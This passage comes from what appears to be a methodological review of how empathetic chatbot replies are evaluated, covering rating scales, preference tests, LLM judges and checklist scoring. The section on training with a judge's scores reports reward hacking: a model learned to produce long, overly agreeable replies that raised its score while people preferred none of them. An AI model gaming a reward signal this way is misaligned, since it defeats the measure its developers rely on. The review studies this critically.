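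The published averages for real systems also don't show how many replies were both empathetic and relevant. The best BERT system averaged 4.03 for empathy and 3.98 for relevance. If its ratings were all 3s and 5s, about half its replies would pass each test, but almost none might pass both. If nearly all its ratings were 4s, nearly every reply would pass both. With these averages, the share of replies passing both tests could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

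This problem comes from how the ratings were reported rather than from the scales. Rashkin and colleagues had each worker rate all three qualities of a reply before moving to the next reply, so the share of replies that reach any chosen mark on all three can be calculated from their data. Using this joint rate can change which model ranks higher. ECM had a higher average pass rate than Seq2seq across two tests, but a smaller share of its replies passed both.

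### Can raters keep the criteria apart?

Separate scales are useful only if people can judge the qualities separately. Across the 16 systems that Rashkin and colleagues compared, average empathy and average relevance ratings have a Pearson correlation of 0.97. This could be because better systems are better at everything, or because of a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of the others.

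The wording of the questions probably contributes to the overlap between empathy and relevance ratings. The relevance question asks whether a reply is appropriate, and a cheerful answer to bad news isn't. Adding a topic label to the BERT system raised its empathy rating from 3.71 to 4.03, slightly more than adding an emotion label did (3.93). It isn't obvious why knowing the topic would make a reply kinder, so raters may have given relevant replies extra credit for empathy, though some of the difference could be chance.

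Evidence from other tasks is more encouraging. Sai and colleagues calculated correlations between criteria in existing sets of human ratings and found that most were below 0.5. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was, which are hard to tell apart. If a halo effect had made every scale measure the same thing, the correlations would have been much higher.

Clear instructions may help raters judge fluency separately from other qualities. *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020) tests programs that turn a formal representation of a sentence's meaning into English. In its pilot, ratings of fluency and of faithfulness to the meaning had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was lower in the main study, perhaps because the instructions were clearer or because fewer sentences were bad in every respect. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing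 the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells raters to score relevance and fluency "separately and independently", which is sensible, but raters may not manage to do so.

A stronger method is to collect the ratings separately. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest in which crowdworkers judged whether sentences sounded natural without seeing the data the sentences were meant to express. Researchers could likewise hide the post from people who rate a chatbot's fluency. That wouldn't separate empathy from relevance, because raters need to see the post to judge both.

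Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, offer some evidence for asking the questions together. When crowdworkers chose between two chatbots' replies, the results were similar whether they were asked which reply they preferred, which sounded more human or which was more interesting. When workers rated one chatbot and saw all three questions together, they called 70% of the strongest model's replies human-like but only 44% interesting. Smith and colleagues suspect that seeing the questions together helped people distinguish them. But the two designs also differed in whether people compared systems, so this is only a hypothesis.

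Inconsistent definitions are a further problem. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) examined 105 papers and found more than 27 criteria. Nearly half the papers that claimed to measure fluency actually measured grammar or naturalness. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) counts 21 differently worded criteria, 11 of which occur in only one paper.

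The definitions of the EmpatheticDialogues scales have changed in the same way. Rashkin and colleagues include whether the rater can understand the reply in fluency, while Li, Chen and colleagues define fluency as grammatical correctness and readability. Empathy originally meant showing understanding of the speaker's feelings, but Chen and colleagues also ask whether the listener shares them.

*E-CORE* (2023) gives raters written guidelines for scores of 1, 3 and 5, and tells them to use 2 and 4 when unsure. The average Spearman correlation between its annotators was 0.64, which is decent agreement on how the replies rank. Spearman correlation doesn't measure agreement on the scores themselves, so a rater who always gave one point less than a colleague would still correlate perfectly with them.

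Raamkumar and Loh object that a single question about understanding is too simple to measure empathy. They propose asking whether the reply consoles the person, explores their situation or sounds judgemental. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) replaces scales with yes/no labels for 16 specific behaviours. One label marks replies that react appropriately to someone's emotions, and another marks replies that misunderstand those emotions or react badly to them. A reply of "I see" could receive neither label, but it would pass the lenient test in the EACM study.

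Finch and colleagues compared these labels with ratings and pairwise choices on 400 conversations with four chatbots, and concluded that the labels measured separate aspects of quality better. Their annotators also practised on three conversations, with feedback, before starting. An earlier pilot showed a limit of judging single replies. CEM, a chatbot designed for empathy, wrote reasonable individual replies, but people who talked to it for 30 turns rated the conversations 1.1 out of 5 on average.

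### Ratings or preferences

Asking people which of two replies is better avoids the problem that some raters are stricter than others. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that such choices are easier because raters don't have to keep a consistent standard in mind. Its experts reached a kappa of 0.83 on 400 pairs of dialogues. Pairwise choices don't guarantee high agreement, however. *CausalScore* (2024) uses them for relevance and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 over 1,800 comparisons.

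All three studies that adopted the EmpatheticDialogues scales added a preference test:

| Comparison | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL against a plain Transformer | 37.3% | 18.7% | 44.0% |
| MoEL against a multitask Transformer | 36.7% | 32.6% | 30.7% |
| EmpDG against MoEL | 35.7% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| EmpHi against MoEL | 45.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |

Lin and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 dialogues. Of these 300 judgements, about 110 favoured MoEL and 98 favoured the multitask system, a difference that could easily be luck. MoEL's lead over the plain Transformer, 112 to 56, is much more convincing. But a preference test only compares replies, so it can't show that either one was good. Workers could choose a tie when both replies were good or when both were bad, and we can't tell which was more common among the ties, which made up 44% of judgements in the Transformer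 comparison.

Smith and colleagues tested whether preferences detect differences better than ratings do. They compared a large chatbot, BlenderBot, with three variants that they expected to be worse. The figures show how often BlenderBot won on overall preference:

| BlenderBot compared with | Choosing between replies at each turn | Choosing between whole conversations | Rating conversations from 1 to 5 |
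|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| A much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| A model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 71% |

No method was best in every case. Side-by-side comparison makes differences in length obvious, which may be a disadvantage if people favour longer replies regardless of content. A nonsensical reply is most noticeable to someone who is still having the conversation. Ratings were best at distinguishing the large model from the small one, but they varied so much from day to day that the researchers had to collect them for all the models at the same time.

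### Empathy that counts only after success

In *Towards Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogs with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) evaluated PEGE, a chatbot meant to empathise with a user and then lead them to a positive emotion. Three crowdworkers gave each dialogue 0 or 1 for guidance, depending on whether the user ended up positive, and the majority decided. They scored empathy only if guidance was 1; otherwise empathy was automatically 0.

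The published empathy score is therefore a joint rate. Dividing it by the guidance rate gives the share of successful dialogues that were also empathetic:

| System | Coherent replies | Guidance | Empathy score | Empathetic share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 19.0% | 26% | 26% | 100% |
| MIME | 22.8% | 30% | 14% | 47% |
| PLATO-2 | 93.4% | 32% | 26% | 81% |
| PLATO-2, further training | 91.6% | 46% | 38% | 83% |
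| PEGE | 94.6% | 70% | 62% | 89% |

A reply doesn't have to be coherent to be rated empathetic, so MoEL ties with PLATO-2 on empathy even though four-fifths of MoEL's replies were incoherent. Under NTCIR-14's rule, those incoherent replies would have scored 0 regardless of their emotion.

Across all five systems, 81% of successful dialogues also met the empathy criterion, and Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expressing empathy first is crucial. The scores can't show that, because nobody recorded how often unsuccessful dialogues were empathetic. If 81% of those were empathetic too, empathy made no difference. Keeping an initially positive user positive counted as success on both criteria, which automatically raises the 81%.

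The users in all 50 dialogues were also simulated, by PLATO-2, so the guidance score measures whether one chatbot could make another sound happier. With real people, the rule would give a chatbot no credit for empathy if it comforted a grieving person well but the person was still sad.

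## Language models as judges of emotional replies

To avoid the cost of repeated human ratings, many researchers now use a large language model, called an LLM judge, to rate replies.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge model's prompt contains the dialogue, the reply and written criteria. The model returns a score, a pass or fail for each criterion, or a choice between two replies. In *ES-MemEval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate a chatbot's emotional support from 1 to 5. They told GPT-4o to look for empathy, reassurance or encouragement based on the user's own experiences, and to score generic replies no higher than 3.

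A language model can judge a reply without writing out a score. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reads the probabilities that a model gives to the digits 1 to 5 and averages the digits, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2.

The reply "i am so happy to hear that" scored 0.76 on BLEU-2 as a response to the driving-test post. A language model judge also receives the post and has learned from its training text how people respond to bad news, so it can fail the cheerful reply. It can also pass a kind reply that shares no words with the reference. Researchers still have to check how often its scores match human scores.

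### Perfect scores that people didn't give

For *EmplifAI* (2026), She, Pereira and colleagues collected Japanese conversations about living with chronic illness. They then had several language models write short dialogues between a patient and a supporter for the same 100 situations. Two of these models, LLM-jp and Swallow, were smaller ones that the researchers had trained further on their own data. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three crowdworkers per dialogue rated the dialogues from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

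| Judge's average / people's average | General empathy | Empathy for the specific emotion | Sense of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 / 4.03 | 4.99 / 3.94 | 5.00 / 3.87 |
| DeepSeek | 4.25 / 4.04 | 4.23 / 3.92 | 4.27 / 3.99 |
| LLM-jp | 2.47 / 3.27 | 2.40 / 3.18 | 2.60 / 2.99 |
| Swallow | 2.30 / 3.16 | 2.05 / 2.74 | 2.20 / 2.82 |

The judge and the crowdworkers both rated the two large models above the two small ones. But the judge scored GPT-o3-pro 0.75 points higher than DeepSeek on general empathy, while the crowdworkers rated them practically the same. The judge's average empathy scores also spanned 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the crowdworkers, so it exaggerated the gaps between systems.

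The researchers read the dialogues where the scores differed most. GPT-o3-pro's replies were polite, accurate and constructive, but one pointed out the patient's mistake and said it wasn't too late to correct it. The human raters cared more about whether the supporter had acknowledged the patient's distress. When the researchers asked Gemini to explain its scores, its answer listed formality, accuracy and suitable advice. This is weak evidence of what determined the scores, because a model can produce a plausible reason that didn't affect them.

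Within each system's dialogues, the Pearson correlation between the judge's and people's scores for general empathy was 0.72 for DeepSeek, 0.61 for LLM-jp and 0.46 for Swallow. It is undefined for GPT-o3-pro because the judge gave all 100 of its dialogues a 5. For empathy with the specific emotion, GPT-o3-pro's correlation was 0.16, but this figure is almost meaningless. The judge's average score was 4.99, so if it gave only whole numbers, one dialogue got a 4 and the other 99 got a 5. The correlation then depends entirely on how people rated that one dialogue.

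### High agreement and a low kappa

ES-MemEval ran into the same problem in its human evaluation. It tests chatbots that support one user over many months, and Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against human ratings on 30 dialogue examples. They did this for two versions of Mistral-24B, one given the user's full history and one that retrieves a few relevant past sessions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

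| Version | Exact agreement | Average difference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Retrieved sessions | 86.7% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The judge agreed with people more often on the second version, but its kappa there was only a third as high. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to a ceiling effect, since people gave nearly all the replies top marks, which left little variation in the ratings.

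This is the prevalence problem again, so neither the low kappa nor the high agreement proves whether the judge is good or bad. That is a problem for Chen and colleagues, who cite exact agreement as a sign that the judge captures meaningful distinctions. Suppose a judge and a person each rate 30 replies, using only 4s and 5s. Both give the same 25 replies a 5 and the same one a 4, and they disagree on the other four, with each giving the higher score twice. They agree on 26 replies, but a judge that gave every reply a 5 without reading it would agree with the person on 27. Testing whether a judge can spot a bad emotional reply requires a test set with enough bad ones.

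Another reason for caution about these scores is that GPT-4o, the judge, also played the user in the conversations and was one of the chatbots under test. When it had access to the user's history, it gave its own replies a perfect 5.00 on memory, personalisation and emotional support. The human check covered only Mistral-24B.

### Which qualities judges get right

In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of the dialogues, 20 from each of six models. The table shows how well the scores from two language-model judges correlated with the experts' ratings.

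| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The language models overrated naturalness when used as judges. The experts gave GPT-5-Nano's dialogues an average of 3.20, while in a separate comparison GPT-5-Nano gave its own dialogues 4.39 and GLM-5 gave them 4.81. GPT-5-Nano also scored adherence uniformly high, while the experts' scores varied more. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the difference on adherence, because the two experts agreed closely on it (weighted kappa 0.79).

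The empathy result looks very poor, and Meng and colleagues conclude that judges miss subtle emotional qualities. A ceiling effect may be partly responsible here too. The experts' average empathy ratings for two of the six models were 4.97 and 4.95, which leaves almost no differences for a judge to detect.

GPT-5-Nano rated its own dialogues lower than GLM-5 did on five of the six qualities, which Meng and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't favour itself. But a strict judge can give its own dialogues lower scores and still lower other models' scores more. GPT-5-Nano ranked itself first and Phi-4 second, while GLM-5 ranked them the other way round.

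*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) found much better agreement on empathy. The study tested five chatbots on simulated users who became steadily more hostile while defending questionable behaviour. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10, and three trained annotators rated 70 dialogues with the same instructions. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o and the annotators' average was 0.65 for empathy, 0.54 for respectful tone, 0.38 for specificity and engagement, and 0.34 for ethical guidance.

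These dialogues were probably easier to rank. GPT-4o's average empathy scores ranged from 4.2 for the weakest chatbot to 7.4 for the strongest, so a judge could get a decent correlation just by recognising the weak one. The annotators' reliability was about the same for ethical guidance (0.69) as for tone (0.68), which doesn't support Deng and colleagues' suggestion that the low figure for ethical guidance reflects lower agreement among people.

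The researchers also repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5, which put the five chatbots in the same overall order but showed almost no difference in empathy between Llama 3 and Emotional-LLaMA, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on emotional conversations. GPT-4o had scored Emotional-LLaMA's replies 0.34 points higher than Llama 3's for empathy. Gemini scored them only 0.02 points higher, and slightly lower when it scored whole dialogues. The apparent effect of the extra training on empathy therefore depends on which model does the scoring.

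Deng and colleagues also report Distinct-n. Cosmo-3B, the weakest chatbot, had the second-highest Distinct-2 (0.79, behind GPT-4o's 0.85). Its replies were the shortest, which helps explain its high score.

### One judge, two panels of people

The studies above used crowdworkers, clinical experts and trained annotators, and the choice of raters can greatly affect how good a judge appears. Narayanan shows this with 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on four qualities. Depending on the quality, the same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', so a researcher who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would have rejected the judge.

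The crowdworkers agreed with each other quite well, which suggests they weren't clicking at random. Each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings as badly as the judge did. Using a judge 64 times larger raised average agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left agreement with the crowdworkers near zero.

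The two panels seem to have been rating different things. Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', whose ratings depended more on the news article. The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore nearly useless for comparing systems, even though they would have passed a standard reliability check. Narayanan doesn't identify why the panels' ratings differed. The panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated everything twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round.

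The gap was found in ratings of summaries and could be smaller or larger for empathy. None of the four studies of emotional dialogue had experts and crowdworkers rate the same replies, so their correlations can't be compared to find the best judge.

### Training a chatbot on a judge's scores

A judge's weaknesses do more damage when a chatbot learns from the judge's scores. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict the next message in DailyDialog conversations. One version wrote 16 candidate replies at a time, and a judge scored each from 0 to 2 on how closely it matched the meaning of the real reply and how much of that reply's information it included. Another version learned directly from the real replies. The researchers tried both with and without letting the model reason before it answered.

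Training on the judge's scores worked in the narrow sense. The average score climbed to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The other measures got worse:

| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | How often people preferred the model's reply to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
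| Real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A log-probability closer to zero means that the model gave the real replies a higher probability. A drop alone wouldn't show that the judge was unreliable, because a good reply can differ from the one a person wrote. The human preferences are stronger evidence against the judge. In a blind test on 100 samples, the models trained on its scores won no comparisons. Their replies were long, overly agreeable and unnecessarily detailed. This is known as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

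The judge in this experiment was a small model with 3 billion parameters, and its criteria rewarded completeness without penalising length. A stronger judge might be harder to exploit. Gandhi and colleagues tried other criteria, including style and intention, but dropped them because the judge's scores agreed poorly with people's.

### Lists of pass-or-fail criteria

A developer can't tell from a score of 3 out of 5 what was wrong with a reply. Some researchers therefore write a list of small requirements for each conversation and have the judge pass or fail the reply on each one.

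*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested voice assistants this way, with 1,712 criteria for 452 conversations, or just under four each. A reply succeeds only if it meets every criterion for its conversation. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, met 82.5% of the criteria in an average conversation but met all of them in only 54.7% of conversations. The judge agreed with human evaluators 93% of the time. The benchmark covers memory, instruction following, consistency and spoken corrections, so it offers no direct evidence about empathy.

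Adding criteria lowers a strict pass rate even if the replies stay the same. Suppose that a chatbot passes each criterion 90% of the time:

| Number of criteria | Average share passed | All passed, if failures are unrelated | All passed, if failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | 20% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 0% |

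If the same 10% of replies failed every criterion, the strict pass rate would stay at 90% no matter how many criteria were added. Real failures usually overlap partly. If failures were unrelated, Gemini's 82.5% pass rate on individual criteria would give a strict rate of about 48% with 3.8 criteria per conversation, somewhat below the actual 54.7%. A strict pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of criteria.

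The strict and average scores can also give quite different comparisons of the same systems. GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview met 57.0% of the criteria on average and Gemma 3n met 43.1%, but their strict rates were nearly equal at 14.8% and 15.5%, a difference of three conversations.

Judging errors also compound, as they did with two labels in the EACM study. If a judge is 93% accurate on each criterion and its errors are unrelated, it would pass a perfect reply on all four only 75% of the time. Requiring a pass on every criterion becomes unworkable with longer lists. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores research reports on about 20 criteria each, and its best judge matched the experts' final labels on 84% of 402 criteria. By the same calculation, a perfect report would pass all 20 about 3% of the time. The experts initially disagreed on 65 of the 402 criteria, so a better judge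 might not help much.

### Weights or an all-must-pass rule

Wang and colleagues use a weighted average instead:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria passed) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

The choice of weights matters most when one criterion is essential. Suppose a reply to the driving-test post should mention the test, suit the person's mood, use correct grammar, stay under 20 words and ask a question. "Haha, failing a driving test is the best! When's the next one?" fails only on mood, while "I'm so sorry you failed your test" fails only because it doesn't ask a question.

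| Rule | Callous reply | Sympathetic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mood counts three times as much as each other criterion | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Every criterion must pass | 0 | 0 |

Only the weighted average distinguishes between the two replies. Under the strict rule, a missing question counts as much as laughing at somebody's failure, so the rule makes sense only if every item on the list is essential, as meaning and emotion arguably are in the EACM study. Another option is to require the essential criteria and average the rest.

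Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, argue against equal weights with a similar example, in which a wrong answer about the capital of France wins because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Their method asks a language model which of two criteria is more important, for every pair and in both orders, and ignores the answer if it changes with the order. It then calculates the weights that best fit all the comparisons. They report that, on six sets of paired replies, these weights predicted which reply people preferred consistently better than equal weights did.

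Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that the rule for combining a judge's decisions into a score made little difference to accuracy. They compared four rules while keeping the criteria and the judge's decisions fixed. Accuracy at picking the better of two replies ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because even the simplest scheme that Qian and colleagues tested weighted each criterion by its importance. They never compared importance weights with equal ones. But Yang and colleagues also claim an advantage over other ways of setting weights, which is harder to reconcile with differences of a point or two. Neither paper tested a rule requiring every criterion to pass or looked specifically at emotional replies.

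### Scores based on emotional words

Researchers can also adapt an embedding metric, which takes less compute than using a language model as a judge. *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies BERTScore in two ways. Emo-BERT compares only the words found in a dictionary of empathy and distress. Emp-BERT compares all the words but takes the embeddings from a model trained to recognise emotions in conversation.

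Their third score, the Empathy-Concern Index (ECI), needs no reference reply. The dictionary gives each word a weight for empathy, meaning concern for the other person, and a weight for distress, meaning the speaker's own discomfort. The basic score is:

S = (sum of empathy weight − distress weight for each dictionary word) ÷ (number of words in the reply)

A ten-word reply containing two dictionary words with differences of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.05. The full index then lowers the score for repetition, excessive length and a poor fit with the context.

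Emo-BERT should be more sensitive than BLEU to the change from "sorry" to "happy", because it ignores most of the words that the two replies share. But like BERTScore, it tends to give opposites similar embeddings, and it still depends on a reference. In this study, another language model wrote the references.

Jin and colleagues compared the scores with people's choices of the more empathetic of two replies:

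| Score | Agreement with people's choices | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Emo-BERT | 75.5% | 0.22 |
| Emp-BERT | 75.0% | 0.13 |
| ECI | 68.5% | 0.04 |

The weak correlations suggest that the scores are not valid stand-ins for human judgement, although the researchers say that 75% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing, confirms that they are. In their main human evaluation, people preferred the new system's reply to the baseline's about 80% of the time. If the agreement figures come from the same kind of pairs, a rule that always chose the new system would have agreed with people more often than any of the three scores did.
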